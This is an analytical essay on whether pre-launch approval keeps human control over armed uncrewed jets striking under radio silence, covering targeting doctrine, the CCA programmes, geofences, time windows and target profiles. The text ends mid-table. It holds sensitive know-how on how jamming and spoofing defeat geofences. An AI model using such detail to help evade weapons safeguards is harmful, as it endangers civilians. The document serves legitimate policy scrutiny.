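# Human control by approval before launch: uncrewed aircraft that strike under radio silence

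## What does radio silence take away from the people who order a strike?

An uncrewed combat aircraft is an armed aircraft with no pilot on board. People direct it by radio from a ground station or another aircraft, and they can use the same link to watch what it does and to stop it. On some missions the aircraft has to stop transmitting because an enemy could find it by its signals, so its software cannot request permission to fire. To let it strike on such a mission, a person has to approve the strike before launch and set where, when and against what the aircraft may use force. Soldiers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about whether a decision made hours ahead still counts as human control over the strike.

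Emissions control is the military term for managing a force's own signals. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026), from the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare, defines it as deliberate restrictions on radios, radars and jammers that lower the chance of detection or interference. The doctrinal wording in the U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* is looser, "the selective and controlled use" of emitters, so a unit under emissions control may still transmit a little. Radio silence is the strictest form, in which the aircraft sends nothing.

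### Why an aircraft goes silent

A radio signal spreads well beyond its intended receiver, so an enemy receiver can pick it up and measure the direction it came from. A second receiver some distance away measures another direction, and the aircraft is where the two lines cross. Link 16, the data link Western aircraft use to exchange tracks and messages, is vulnerable to this. ADBR's *Advanced Data Links* explains that Link 16's frequencies are well known, and that an adversary's intelligence receivers can detect the aircraft on the network and potentially locate them. Encryption hides a message's content but not the fact that it was sent. Command posts on the ground have the same problem, and *If you emit, you die*, a paper on the Australian Army site The Cove, lists radio silence among the remedies.

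The problem is worse for a stealth aircraft, because its shape and coating return very little of a radar's energy but do nothing to hide the aircraft's own transmissions. A radar pulse has to travel out and back, so its echo weakens with the fourth power of the range, while a transmission travels one way and weakens with the square. Doubling the range cuts the echo to a sixteenth but the transmission only to a quarter. How far away a receiver can detect the aircraft's transmissions depends on the power and direction of the signal, but it can easily be farther than a radar could see the aircraft. The receiver also emits nothing, as Peter Emmett pointed out in an article for the Royal Air Force, so the aircraft gets no warning that anyone is listening.

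Naval officers have long argued about what a force gives up by staying silent. A 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article put the choice as "to radiate or not to radiate": a force can use its sensors and networks in full, or give some of them up to become harder to target. Emmett's view that a platform which never emits could hardly do a useful job now looks too strong, at least for finding targets. Military Aerospace's *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate autonomy at exercise using IR sensing* (2026) describes a demonstration on 24 February 2026 in which General Atomics and the U.S. Air Force flew an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet used as a test bed. The aircraft worked out the range and position of airborne targets from infrared observations, without using radar. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Passive IR-Based Autonomy*, the stated purpose was to detect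 and locate threats while staying electronically quiet. An aircraft can therefore find a target without transmitting, but it still has to transmit to show the target to anyone.

Crewed bombers already fly strikes with little communication. In June 2025 seven American B-2 stealth bombers flew 18 hours from Missouri to strike nuclear sites in Iran with "minimal communications", Breaking Defense (2025) reported from the Pentagon's press conference. The official account, Olay's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*, uses nearly the same phrase. Some contact was still possible, and neither account details what the bombers sent or received. But each B-2 had two pilots, who could look at the situation, doubt their orders and bring the bombs home. Without pilots, that last check has to move into software or into decisions that people make before take-off.

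### What contact allows

With a two-way link, an operator can see what the aircraft's sensors see, confirm that the object in the picture is the one named in the order, approve the release of the weapon, and call off the strike. Seeing and confirming the target require the aircraft to send its picture to the operator, while approving or cancelling the strike requires the operator to send a message to the aircraft.

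Under radio silence an aircraft stops transmitting, but it can still receive. Commanders lose its view of the target and any confirmation based on that view, but they can keep the power to call the strike off. The aircraft can listen on a receive-only link, much as submarines have long listened to naval broadcasts, and an enemy who traces the signal finds the transmitting station, not the aircraft. A commander could technically also send a "go" code five minutes before the strike, but that approval would rest on reports from a satellite, another aircraft or an agent on the ground, rather than on what the aircraft itself had found.

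Under radio silence, the aircraft also can't acknowledge a recall order, so the person who sent it doesn't know whether it arrived until the aircraft returns to base or hits its target.

An aircraft under radio silence transmits nothing but can still receive orders. Jamming can block those orders by drowning the aircraft's receiver in noise. A commander who counts on being able to recall a silent aircraft is therefore also counting on the enemy not to jam the recall.

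Engineers are working on alternatives to complete radio silence. ADBR describes data links with a low probability of detection. *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, an industry-style article from Mobility Engineering Technology, foresees aircraft that stay off the network and send a short burst only when they find particular military units under conditions that people set beforehand, which would keep a person in the most critical decisions. If this works, it would restore much of what silence removes. But the aircraft would need to transmit near its target, and on a strike against air defences that is usually where enemy receivers are closest. Even a link with a low probability of detection could be detected. Some commanders will accept that risk on some missions and prefer silence on others.

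### Remotely piloted, supervised and autonomous

The effect of radio silence depends on how much the aircraft relies on people. A person steers a remotely piloted aircraft and fires its weapons through a radio link, and most military drones are still close to this. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, that today's uncrewed systems depend on a continuous link to an operator, and that most of them fall or drift off course if it is cut. Such aircraft cannot carry out a strike under radio silence.

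In supervised operation, software flies the aircraft while a person assigns tasks, watches and can step in. The American programmes described below follow this model. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a set of U.S. Air Force briefing slides from 2026, contrasts direct control of remotely piloted aircraft with "intent-based commands and monitoring" and describes the new aircraft as "battle managed" in teams, not flown. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, an F-22 pilot gave one uncrewed jet broad tactical instructions from the cockpit in October 2026, and the jet's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

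Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it finds and attacks targets with no further human action. Such weapons are not new. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022) describes the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for a signal that matches a stored library of enemy radars, then flies at the source and destroys it. Its maker openly calls it autonomous. The Harpy can only hunt things that transmit, and other aircraft keep radio silence because transmitting exposes them in the same way.

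Under radio silence, the supervisor at the console can no longer monitor the aircraft or intervene, so the aircraft no longer counts as supervised. It either holds its fire or strikes on authority that someone gave it earlier. If a person chose a particular building before take-off, the aircraft is doing roughly what cruise missiles have done for decades. If the person approved a target class, such as any launcher of a certain model, software picks the individual launcher, and in the terms of US policy the weapon has selected and engaged a target by itself.

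### One mission, hour by hour

Suppose an air force wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar behind enemy lines. At 20:00 a commander approves the strike and its limits. At 22:00 a stealthy uncrewed jet takes off, and from then on it transmits nothing. At 02:00 it releases its weapon. Until takeoff, people can change any part of the plan, including swapping the target, shrinking the area or cancelling the flight. After that, their options depend on the radio link.

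| Link during the flight | Last moment a person sees through the aircraft's sensors | Last moment a person can change anything |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way contact | 02:00 | 02:00 |
| Silent, receive-only link working | 22:00 | Shortly before 02:00 |
| Silent, nothing gets through | 22:00 | 22:00 |

If a column of refugees stops for the night beside the radar at 01:00, an operator with two-way contact has a fair chance of seeing them and stopping the strike. With a receive-only link, somebody has to notice the column by other means, connect it with this mission, find an officer with the authority to recall the aircraft and send the order, all within the hour and with no reply from the aircraft. If no message can reach the aircraft, nobody can stop the strike, even if someone notices the refugees. By then the approval is five hours old, and the last chance to change it passed three hours ago.

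The middle case is the easiest to overrate. In theory a person can intervene until almost the last minute, but news must first reach whoever can send the order, so the useful deadline is earlier by however long that takes.

### What is flying, and what its operators say about firing

The most advanced programme with public documentation is the U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that are to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first batch has two types, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, which followed in October. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that both companies received production contracts in June 2026. ExecutiveGov gives the goal as 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 overall. Both types were still in test at the end of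 2026, and were due to take part in a December exercise called Emerald Flag, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

The Fury and the Vengeance have both now fired a missile. In the Fury's test, which the Air Force announced on 15 July 2026, the missile was inert and the target was simulated. Anduril's software searched for the target, locked on and computed the intercept, while a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*. The Vengeance fired from an internal weapons bay in November. Rogoway (2026) points out in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that carrying missiles inside keeps the aircraft's radar signature small, which matters at the leading edge of combat, where the Air Force means to send these aircraft. A careless transmission there would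 reveal the aircraft despite its small radar signature.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to fire belongs exclusively to a human operator, who keeps command and control "at all times". It does not explain what happens when the operator and the aircraft are out of contact. Taken literally, "at all times" means that a CCA without a link may not shoot, so these aircraft could not fly the 02:00 strike. But in the same release General Dale White, who oversees the programme, praised the aircraft's ability to carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". If a pilot can set those parameters at 20:00 as well as at 01:59, the promise could be compatible with a silent strike. The literal reading seems closer to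 what the Air Force has shown so far, since a person gave the fire order in July, but the statement leaves it largely unclear what the aircraft will do in a war.

New Atlas attributed the July procedure to standard US combat protocol, which it believed forbids autonomous weapon release. This is a common mistake, which Allen found senior officers making in 2021. He explained that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban such release but requires a demanding senior review. He was describing the 2012 text, and a presidential memorandum ordered an update in June 2026. Still, the Air Force's promise looks like its own decision about this programme, which it could revise, rather than a requirement of the directive.

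The Navy has come closer to the case of radio silence, though only in planning software. General Atomics, which makes the Avenger, announced in *CAMP Initiative To Demonstrate Advanced Mission Planning, AI Model Management* (April 2026) that the Navy had selected it for a project that would let planners configure AI decision thresholds and rules of engagement (a force's orders on when and against whom it may use weapons) along with the rest of a mission. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues had argued for something similar in CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* (2024). They expected uncrewed aircraft that strike supply lines behind the front to need preplanned mission profiles, with people encoding the rules of engagement.

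Ceder (2026), in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, reports that in the September demonstration Navy staff wrote a plan telling an Avenger what to do and when, sent it to the aircraft and watched it comply. Ceder mentions no weapon or rules-of-engagement settings. The Navy has therefore shown that an uncrewed jet can carry out a written plan, but on the public record, putting permission to fire into such a plan is still an aim of the project.

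Other tests are more relevant to flying without close control than to firing without it. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, described target drones that, directed by a simulated F/A-18, defended patrol areas against simulated intruders beyond the remote operator's visual range. In February, General Atomics flew a Vengeance for more than four hours, about as long as the invented mission takes from take-off to strike. But Taylor reported in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that a person at a ground console sent it mission-level commands.

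The evidence is thinner outside the United States. Rogoway notes that Turkey and Australia have also test-fired missiles from comparable jets, the Kizilelma and the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, but doesn't say who would authorize a shot if contact failed. Russia is the hardest to judge. Bondar and Mande at CSIS write that nobody has fielded full autonomy on board the aircraft, and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Later in the same paper they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Perhaps they mean a narrower kind of autonomy the second time. If the second statement is accurate, Russia is already using weapons that need nobody's approval at the moment of attack.

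## What do people decide before launch, and who decides it?

The approval at 20:00 in the invented mission comes near the end of a long series of decisions that armed forces call targeting, in which they choose targets, rank them and match a weapon or some other means to each. The fullest public description of the American procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon revised it in 2024 and again in 2026, but neither revision is public, so details may have changed. The American procedure has six phases, and NATO's are much the same.

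The phases overlap and have no fixed length, but air missions follow a timetable. An American air staff usually works on at least five daily flying orders at once: one it is assessing, today's, tomorrow's, the order for the day after, and one whose objectives it is still working out 72 hours or more ahead. If a strike on the radar at 02:00 on Thursday is part of the regular plan, planning normally starts by Monday.

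### From an objective to a list of targets

The earliest decisions are political. Merel Ekelhof explains in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that in NATO the North Atlantic Council, where the member states sit, decides whether to intervene. It then sets objectives, constraints and broad sets of permitted targets, such as air defences. The joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in the operation, turns these into working guidance on which targets matter most, what evidence is enough to identify one, what forces may do to it, and who may approve the target list. All this happens weeks or months before most strikes, though the commander can revise the guidance at any time.

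Intelligence analysts then study how the enemy's forces fit together. For air defences, they work out how the radars, missile batteries and command posts depend on one another and which losses would do the most damage. Ekelhof found that this can take many months and should begin in peacetime, which is politically awkward when the other country is not yet an enemy. Some states do it anyway. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), published by the London defence institute RUSI, reports that Israel "banks" targets before a conflict and that AI-enabled databases track and update thousands of them.

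Each candidate target gets a folder with its location, its function, images and legal notes. If the commander thinks analysts might have misread a candidate, intelligence agencies can vet it, but this check is optional because the agencies don't have enough staff to vet every candidate. A validation board then asks whether striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and whether the law of war and the rules of engagement allow it. Targets that pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack them, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

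A separate no-strike list names places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. Staff update the list continuously, but it protects only places that someone has entered on it.

About two days before the strike, the land, air, sea and special operations commands nominate targets. The air staff usually merges the nominations into one ranked list, and the joint force commander approves it or delegates that power. There are often more targets than aircraft, so planners draw a line on the list where they expect resources to run out. In the invented mission, the radar has to be above that line.

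### Weapon, civilian harm and legal advice

Specialists work out what type of weapon a strike needs and how many, using models that account for the target's size and hardness, the height of release and the angle of fall. In the same phase, trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians and civilian buildings. A commander weighs that estimate against the military gain. If the expected harm passes a threshold set for the region, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

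These estimates depend on where the target is. An analyst can calculate what a particular bomb would do to the houses around a radar at a known site, but doesn't know which houses to look at if the radar can drive twenty kilometres before the aircraft arrives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that estimates from this phase hold only for particular conditions, and that fairly minor changes can make them inaccurate.

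A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander decides. The doctrine calls for a staff judge advocate to be immediately available at every level of command, from early in the process.

The commander then approves, rejects or changes the plan. The air staff assigns aircraft and weapons to the targets and tells each unit what to attack in an order issued about a day before the strike.

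### The last hours before take-off

The unit that will fly the mission checks the work again. The U.S. Air Force instruction *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (8 June 2026) puts targeting analysts in the cell that plans each mission. They verify the choice of weapon and can measure the coordinates and estimate civilian harm themselves. If they change the weapon solution that headquarters ordered, they must send the change to the target engagement authority, the officer with the power to order the strike, who validates it before the mission. In the invented mission, that officer gives the approval at 20:00 on Wednesday, two to three days after planning normally starts and six hours before the weapon falls.

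The analysts also build target folders to brief the planners and the aircrew. An uncrewed jet has no crew to brief, so somebody has to load the route, the coordinates or sensor signature of the radar, the boundaries, the time window and the number of weapons it may use into it as data. The aircraft lacks any information the planners leave out. For example, a folder might note that farm workers sleep in a shed by the road. A pilot who had read the note might remember it over the target, but it affects the uncrewed jet only if a planner has turned it into a boundary or a condition. The last person to handle the strike may well be a planner or technician checking that the data match the order.

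With crewed aircraft, staff keep checking after take-off whether the target still matters and whether they have its position right. Target identification starts before the attack and continues through it, in coordination with the people controlling the mission. When an uncrewed aircraft flies under radio silence, its software has to make the final identification, and damage assessment has to wait until the aircraft lands unless another source observed the strike.

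### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The sections above describe deliberate targeting, in which people plan a strike against something they already know about. Some of these targets have a set time of attack. Others are "on call", meaning the attack is planned but does not begin until somebody finds the target. Mobile radars and missile launchers are often on-call targets.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets found too late to include in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. It has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the "target" step, people confirm that the object is a lawful target and meets the commander's guidance, check the restrictions, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon and approve the attack. On-call targets go through the same steps when they appear, so a strike can begin as deliberate targeting and end as dynamic targeting.

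People normally approve an attack after a sensor has located the target, when they can see what is around it. An aircraft under radio silence finds, fixes and tracks the target alone and cannot send back what it found, so people have to approve the attack before anyone knows where it will happen.

Even when radios work, the doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is to do as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible in advance for urgent and fleeting targets. Ekelhof reports that NATO members ran short of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans, in Libya and in the campaign against Islamic State. A force in that position mostly reacts to what appears. An air force that expected such a shortage, and whose aircraft had to stay silent because of enemy defences, would have good reason to approve types of target rather than particular ones.

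### Three kinds of approval

What people decide before launch depends on the kind of target they approve. They can approve a fixed site, such as a radar station in a known building; a chosen mobile target, meaning a particular vehicle or group that a person has picked out, such as a radar that analysts have followed for a week; or a target class in an area, such as any radar of a certain model inside a marked box. The table shows who or what answers the main questions when the aircraft is silent.

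| Question | Fixed site | Chosen mobile target | Target class in an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| What type of object may the aircraft strike? | People | People | People |
| Which individual object? | People | People | Software |
| Where is it? | People | Software | Software |
| Does the object in view fit the approval? | Usually assumed from the position | Software | Software |
| How much civilian harm to expect? | People, for that place | People, for the likely places | People, for the area as a whole |

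When the target is a fixed site, the aircraft mainly has to know its own position and release the weapon at the right point. People have already chosen the target and estimated the civilian harm at that specific place. Their approval can still be wrong, or out of date by the time the aircraft arrives, but the software does not choose what to strike.

When the chosen target can move, the software has more to do, because it has to search for the target and then recognize it. Recognizing an individual vehicle is harder than recognizing its model. Two radars of the same type look nearly alike from the air, and unless the aircraft can tell them apart by some other sign, it will attack the first matching radar it finds near the last known position. The commander has approved an attack on one vehicle, but the software is in effect looking for any vehicle of that type in a small area. I expect many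 approvals of this kind to work this way in practice.

When people approve a class of target, such as a type of radar, they may not know whether any such radar is in the area. The software chooses which ones to attack and how many, up to the number of weapons allowed. Nobody has looked at the particular radar that gets hit or at what is beside it.

### Long-range drones already work this way

Most strikes that people decide entirely before launch now use cheap one-way attack drones, not stealthy jets. Russia has launched tens of thousands of long-range drones at Ukraine, many of them the Geran-2, a Russian-made version of Iran's Shahed-136. Ukraine sends its own against refineries, depots and arms factories deep inside Russia. The typical drone steers by satellite navigation and inertial sensors to coordinates that a crew loaded on the ground, and destroys itself on impact. At about 180 kilometres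 an hour, it needs five hours to reach a target 900 kilometres away, longer than the invented jet flies before its strike.

These drones are the large exception to Bondar and Mande's point that today's uncrewed aircraft depend on a continuous link. Before launch, people approve an attack on a fixed site. Most of the drones need no operator after that, and for most, nobody can call off the attack. However, Ukrainian specialists have found cameras and radio modems on some Gerans, which would let an operator steer them late in the flight.

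Deciding on a strike hours ahead is not unusual. It is harder to judge whether the decisions about drone strikes are careful, because neither side publishes how its staffs choose and check the targets. When a Geran hits an apartment block, an outsider often can't tell whether staff chose that building as the target, jamming pushed the drone off course, or air defences brought it down there.

### Control spread over many people

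People who debate autonomous weapons in public tend to picture one person with a finger on the trigger. Ekelhof, a legal researcher then at VU University Amsterdam, tested whether that picture matches how armed forces work. She took part in targeting courses, wargames and conferences, watched exercises, and interviewed or talked with more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, weapons planners, commanders and legal advisers.

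She found that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, and that much of the selection of targets happens in the second phase, when analysts develop them, before any weapon is fired. Intelligence staff do most of this work. Some of the people she consulted put their share of targeting at 85 to 90 per cent. That is an impression, not a measurement, but the share would be striking even if the estimate were well off. She concludes that debate about control should cover the whole process, including the software that sorts images and suggests targets, because that software can affect which targets are listed without being part of any weapon.

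If she is right, the person who releases the weapon in a planned strike controls less than it seems. A pilot who bombs a bridge on the daily order didn't choose the bridge, estimate the harm or decide that the law allowed it. Most of the human decisions would remain without the pilot. CNA (2018), an American research organization that analyses military operations, reached a similar view from battlefield experience. It concluded that a policy covering only the decision to fire will not protect civilians adequately, and that safeguards are needed throughout targeting, policy and testing. Mark Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already argued that weapons which perform targeting tasks without direct human input could be lawful in many situations, provided people follow steps like NATO's and decide when and how to use them.

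Ekelhof's argument applies only partly to a silent aircraft. Her study deals mainly with deliberate targeting in Western forces. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned the research, and the defence ministry cleared the material for release, so it is a view from inside, though that doesn't make it wrong. More important, her argument fits a fixed site best, because people have finished selecting that target by take-off. When they approve a target class, they select only a type of target, and the individual radar is chosen at the end of the process, where there is no longer a person. The pilot's small share of the decisions also includes comparing the plan with what is there at the time, which nobody earlier in the chain can do.

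Another objection is that if so many people share control, perhaps none of them has it. For example, an analyst might mislabel a civilian lorry in a blurred image as a radar vehicle, and a second analyst might copy the label into the folder. The lawyer would then give sound advice about attacking a radar, the commander would approve it as one item on a long list, and the planner would load the coordinates correctly. Everyone after the first analyst would have done the job properly, but none of them would have looked at the image again. Ekelhof acknowledges this danger. She writes that a decision at one link limits the decisions of people further along, and that new technology in the chain could leave a lack of accountability if armed forces introduce it carelessly.

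Military authorities know that errors made early in targeting can carry through to the strike. FAS's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* quotes a 2016 Pentagon manual warning that poor target development can have "negative strategic repercussions". The issue arose again in 2026, when an attack hit a school beside a naval base at Minab in Iran and the Pentagon opened an investigation.

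The official answer to the objection is that one person is responsible for the decision. Under the 2018 doctrine, vetting by intelligence agencies clarifies the risk of a strike for the commander but does not reduce or share it. But a commander can be fully responsible for a strike and still know very little about it. The objection seems to me strongest where no one reviews the strike as a whole once all its parts are in place. An operator watching the target over a two-way link can sometimes catch a mistake an analyst made days before. If the aircraft is silent, the last chance to catch it is the review before take-off, so whoever does that review needs time and access to the original evidence as well as the labels.

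People may be getting less time to review each target. Defence Industry Europe reported in March 2026 that Cooper, the American commander speaking about the Iran campaign, said AI was speeding up processes that used to take hours or days, while people still gave the final authorization. This helps if it gives reviewers longer with each target, but if it produces more targets for the same reviewers, each one gets less attention.

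### The doctrine of April 2026

The latest American targeting doctrine anticipates a smaller role for people. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

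The same text warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and of relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It also keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their areas. Its caution that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking" appears in the same words in the 2018 edition. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The chapter and the official's statement can both be true, because the chapter describes a possible future and the official was describing the present.

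A silent aircraft sends nothing back, so nobody can monitor it in the sense the doctrine seems to intend. Bloomberg's account does not specify which actions the AI would initiate. If they include nominating targets at headquarters, people can monitor that well enough before launch. If they include choosing a radar and firing at it from a silent jet, nobody could monitor that, and the doctrine's other phrase, "completely autonomous", comes closer to describing the aircraft, which would act within whatever limits people had loaded at 20:00.

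## How do limits on area, time and target class restrict what the aircraft may strike?

If a commander approves a target class, nobody chooses the individual radar, so any control people want over the strike has to be set as limits that software can check. Together, these limits form the engagement envelope, which defines where the aircraft may fire, when, at what type of object, how many times and under what conditions. At 02:00 in the invented mission, the jet's software compares its position with a stored boundary, its clock with a time window and its sensor readings with a stored description of the target. The jet may release a weapon only if all of these checks pass. Otherwise it follows its default rule, which is normally to hold fire or return.

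The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time frame and area that commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it has to stop or get more input from an operator. A silent aircraft can't request that input, so in practice it has to stop. The 2012 version of the directive mentioned only time, and the 2023 revision added geographic area (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*).

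### The boundary on the map

A geofence is a boundary stored in the aircraft's software. Planners enter it as a list of corner points and can exclude areas inside it, such as the area around a hospital. It can limit where the aircraft may fly, where it may fire, or both. In flight, the software repeatedly checks whether a position is inside the boundary. This check is simple geometry and seldom fails, but it can give the wrong answer if the position is inaccurate.

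An aircraft inside the approved area can see and hit things outside it, so a limit on firing must apply to the target's position as well as the aircraft's. The software calculates the target's position from the aircraft's own position, the direction in which the sensor points and the estimated distance. At 20 kilometres, a one-degree error in direction moves the calculated position by about 350 metres, which could put a vehicle on the wrong side of a road that planners used as the boundary. Infrared sensors like the one the Avenger carried in its February test measure direction well but must infer distance, so the error along the line of sight is usually larger.

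The target can also leave the approved area after the aircraft fires. If a missile takes three minutes to arrive, a radar truck driving at 40 km/h can travel two kilometres before it hits. A missile that tracks the truck will follow it across the boundary unless the missile has its own geofence.

The aircraft normally gets its position from satellite navigation, which is accurate to a few metres and works under radio silence because the receiver does not transmit. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the aircraft, so a jammer can overpower them. The aircraft then relies on inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation, to calculate its movement since the last good position. Small errors accumulate in this calculation, and a common rule of thumb for a good aircraft system is a drift of about one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) per hour.

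Suppose the aircraft may strike only inside a box of 10 by 10 kilometres. To be reasonably sure of firing only inside it, the software must keep a margin from each edge equal to the possible error in the aircraft's position. After one hour without satellite signals, the usable area shrinks from 100 square kilometres to 40. After two hours it is 7, and before the end of the third it is zero. The rule of thumb gives a typical error, not the largest possible one, so a careful planner would allow a wider margin, and the usable area would disappear sooner. If the software is not programmed to shrink the box, the aircraft will keep passing the area test even though its estimated position may be wrong by several kilometres.

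False satellite signals, known as spoofing, are harder to deal with than jamming because a jammed receiver shows that it has lost the signal, while a spoofed one gives a precise but wrong position. Software can detect spoofing by comparing the satellite position with the inertial one, or by matching camera images against stored pictures of the ground. However, an enemy who shifts the false position slowly can keep the error within the inertial sensors' normal drift, and cameras are of little use over cloud or snow. Matching terrain height is another option, but it usually needs a radar altimeter, which transmits, although in a narrow downward beam.

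Planners therefore have to decide what the aircraft should do when its position becomes uncertain. If it holds fire, an enemy can protect a radar with a jammer alone. If it carries on with the attack, the geofence stops working wherever the enemy has put jammers. Air forces that expect heavy jamming will be tempted to let it carry on.

A planner can also enter the wrong boundary. Swapping two digits in a coordinate may place it around the next valley, and no onboard check would reveal the mistake, because the aircraft would be inside the boundary it was given.

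### The clock

The time window is the period in which the authority to strike is valid. Planners have to specify whether the missile's release or its impact must fall inside it. Suppose the window runs from 01:45 to 02:15 and the missile flies for four minutes. A missile released at 02:14 lands at 02:18. If the window closes at 02:15 because friendly troops enter the area then, the limit should apply to the moment of impact.

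Clock drift is a minor problem, since even an ordinary quartz clock gains or loses less than a second in four hours. Mistakes in entering the time are more likely. Military staff normally plan in Coordinated Universal Time, and a planner who enters local time instead can shift the time window by an hour or more. Spoofed satellite signals can also set the clock wrong if the software takes its time from them.

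If the jet has 3,200 kilometres to fly at a planned ground speed of 800 km/h, the flight should take four hours. A headwind 50 km/h stronger than forecast makes it 16 minutes late, so it arrives at 02:16, one minute after its authority to strike lapsed. A pilot could radio for an extension. On a receive-only link, a commander could send the silent jet an extension but would not know that it was late. The jet therefore risks the flight through enemy defences and brings its weapons home unused.

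A wide window, such as 01:00 to 04:00, would leave enough time for an aircraft delayed by the headwind, but one that arrived on time could then search for two hours. It is better to combine a late closing time with a short search that starts on arrival. For example, the aircraft may begin searching at any time before 04:00 but may search for no more than 20 minutes. Richard Moyes makes a related distinction in *Target profiles* (2019), a paper from Article 36, a British organization that presses for public scrutiny of weapons. He argues that the area and period in which sensors can trigger force are what matter, and these can be much smaller than the distance the aircraft flies and the time it spends in the air.

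The time limit also has to apply to the weapon. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles until it finds something to attack. If the jet releases one at 02:10, it can keep searching after the window has closed unless it has its own timer to switch it off or destroy it.

Even a time window that works perfectly limits only when the aircraft may strike, and the facts that justified an approval can change long before the approval expires.

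### From a class of targets to a sensor pattern

A person can approve strikes on "any radar of this model", but the software has to match a pattern of measurements. Moyes calls this the target profile, meaning the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force. The oldest profiles are mechanical. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes when something heavier than about 10 kilograms presses on it, and an anti-vehicle mine might require more than 150 kilograms. The designers had soldiers or tanks in mind, but an animal can set off the lighter mine and a loaded farm cart the heavier one. Newer profiles use the heat of an engine, the sound of a ship or the shape of a radar echo.

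What a commander means to attack always differs somewhat from what fits the target profile. A narrow profile will miss real targets, perhaps because a crew has hung a net over the vehicle, and a loose one will include things nobody wanted to hit. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If a commander sends it after armoured vehicles where civilians also drive, it can hit either. Moyes thinks the commander could not excuse this afterwards by saying that nobody had explained that civilian vehicles fit the profile. He puts part of the duty on the weapon's testers. If they try it only against armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles, they have left out the fact commanders most need to know, which is that it can also hit civilian vehicles.

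Machine learning makes target profiles harder to understand. Engineers train a network on thousands of images, and the profile is whatever the network learned from them. No one can read it directly, and objects that trigger it by mistake may look nothing like the target to a person. Moyes suggests requiring users to understand the profiles in their weapons and raises the option of banning profiles that change during a mission, because the aircraft would then use a different profile from the one the commander approved.

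Engineers can also limit the target class through their choice of sensor. The Harpy recognizes radars by their transmissions, which ordinary trucks don't produce, so far fewer civilian objects look like a target to it than to a weapon that relies on shape or heat. But a radar crew that expects an attack can switch the radar off. To find the radar then, an aircraft must rely on shape or heat, and from above a radar on a truck can look a lot like any other truck.

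Lawyers disagree on whether the "specific military objective" that the law requires can be a class of targets, according to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute. It is therefore not settled whether approving a class is precise enough.

### How many of the matches are real targets?

A commander who approves a class needs to know how many of the objects that the software matches will be real targets. Let T be the number of real targets in the area and C the number of civilian look-alikes. Let d be the detection rate, the share of real targets that the software matches, and f the false-match rate, the share of look-alikes that it matches by mistake. The software then matches dT real targets and fC look-alikes on average, so:

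share of matches that are real targets = dT / (dT + fC)

The formula is an application of Bayes' rule. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies it to people whom a surveillance system flags, and calls it a "base-rate trap" to judge a system by its accuracy alone when real targets are rare. Kish, Jacques and Pachter derived the formula at the U.S. Air Force's graduate school for munitions that search an area on their own, in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (2005). Their version uses the number of targets and false targets per unit of area instead of their total number.

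The figures in this example are invented. Four truck-mounted radars are in the area. The software detects 90 per cent of them (d = 0.9) and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian trucks for radars (f = 0.02). The aircraft looks at each vehicle once.

| Civilian trucks in the area | Radars matched, on average | Trucks matched, on average | Share of matches that are radars |
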